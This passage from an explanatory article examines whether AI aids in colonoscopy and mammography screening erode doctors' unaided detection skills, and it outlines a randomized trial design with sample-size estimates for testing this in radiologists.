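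The reply also cites a study by Orzeszko and colleagues in which training with an aid improved trainees' later colonoscopies. So for some doctors, concurrent marks may do more to teach searching than to weaken it.

### The missing study in radiology

No known study has measured radiologists' unaided reading before and after months of routine AI use. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found only one study in any field of medicine with direct evidence of skill loss, the Polish one. Lehman and colleagues found in 2015 that radiologists who read both with and without CAD were less sensitive with it, but that result describes their performance while the aid was on. If CAD had also weakened their unaided reading, the comparison would have understated the harm.

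The colonoscopy results may not apply to breast screening. A doctor performing a colonoscopy has to steer the camera behind folds in the bowel wall, and software cannot mark a polyp that the camera never shows. Some of the fall in the Polish doctors' detection rate might therefore reflect how they handled the camera, whereas a mammogram already shows the breast before the radiologist starts to search. However, screening radiologists might give up careful searching more easily, because it rarely leads them to a cancer, while the Polish doctors found an adenoma in about one patient in four.

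Researchers could test whether reading order matters by randomly assigning radiologists to use the same AI either concurrently or as a second reader for a year. The second-reader group's workstations would withhold the AI's marks until the radiologist had recorded a decision. A third group would read without AI, to show how much radiologists' performance changes over a year without it. All three groups would read without AI at the start and end of the year.

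Measuring the difference through ordinary screening results would be slow. Based on the American figures from Onega and colleagues, detecting a fall in sensitivity from 87% to 82% would take about 820 cancers in each group, or roughly 134,000 mammograms (at 80% power and a 5% significance level). On AI-off days, researchers could instead add known cancer cases to the radiologists' normal work, as Evans and colleagues did to study how the rarity of cancer affects detection.

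The radiologists should also take a formal test without AI. If they missed more of the added cancers in their normal work but did as well as before on the test, they would probably have developed a poor habit. If they did worse in both, they would more likely have lost skill. Testing them again after several weeks without AI would show whether they recovered.

The result would also help clinics decide whether occasional unaided sessions are enough to maintain radiologists' skills. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend such sessions, along with separate checks on performance with and without AI. The sessions would take less time than reading every case unaided. But the Polish doctors worked without AI on about half of their patients, and if their decline was real, that much unaided work did not prevent it.
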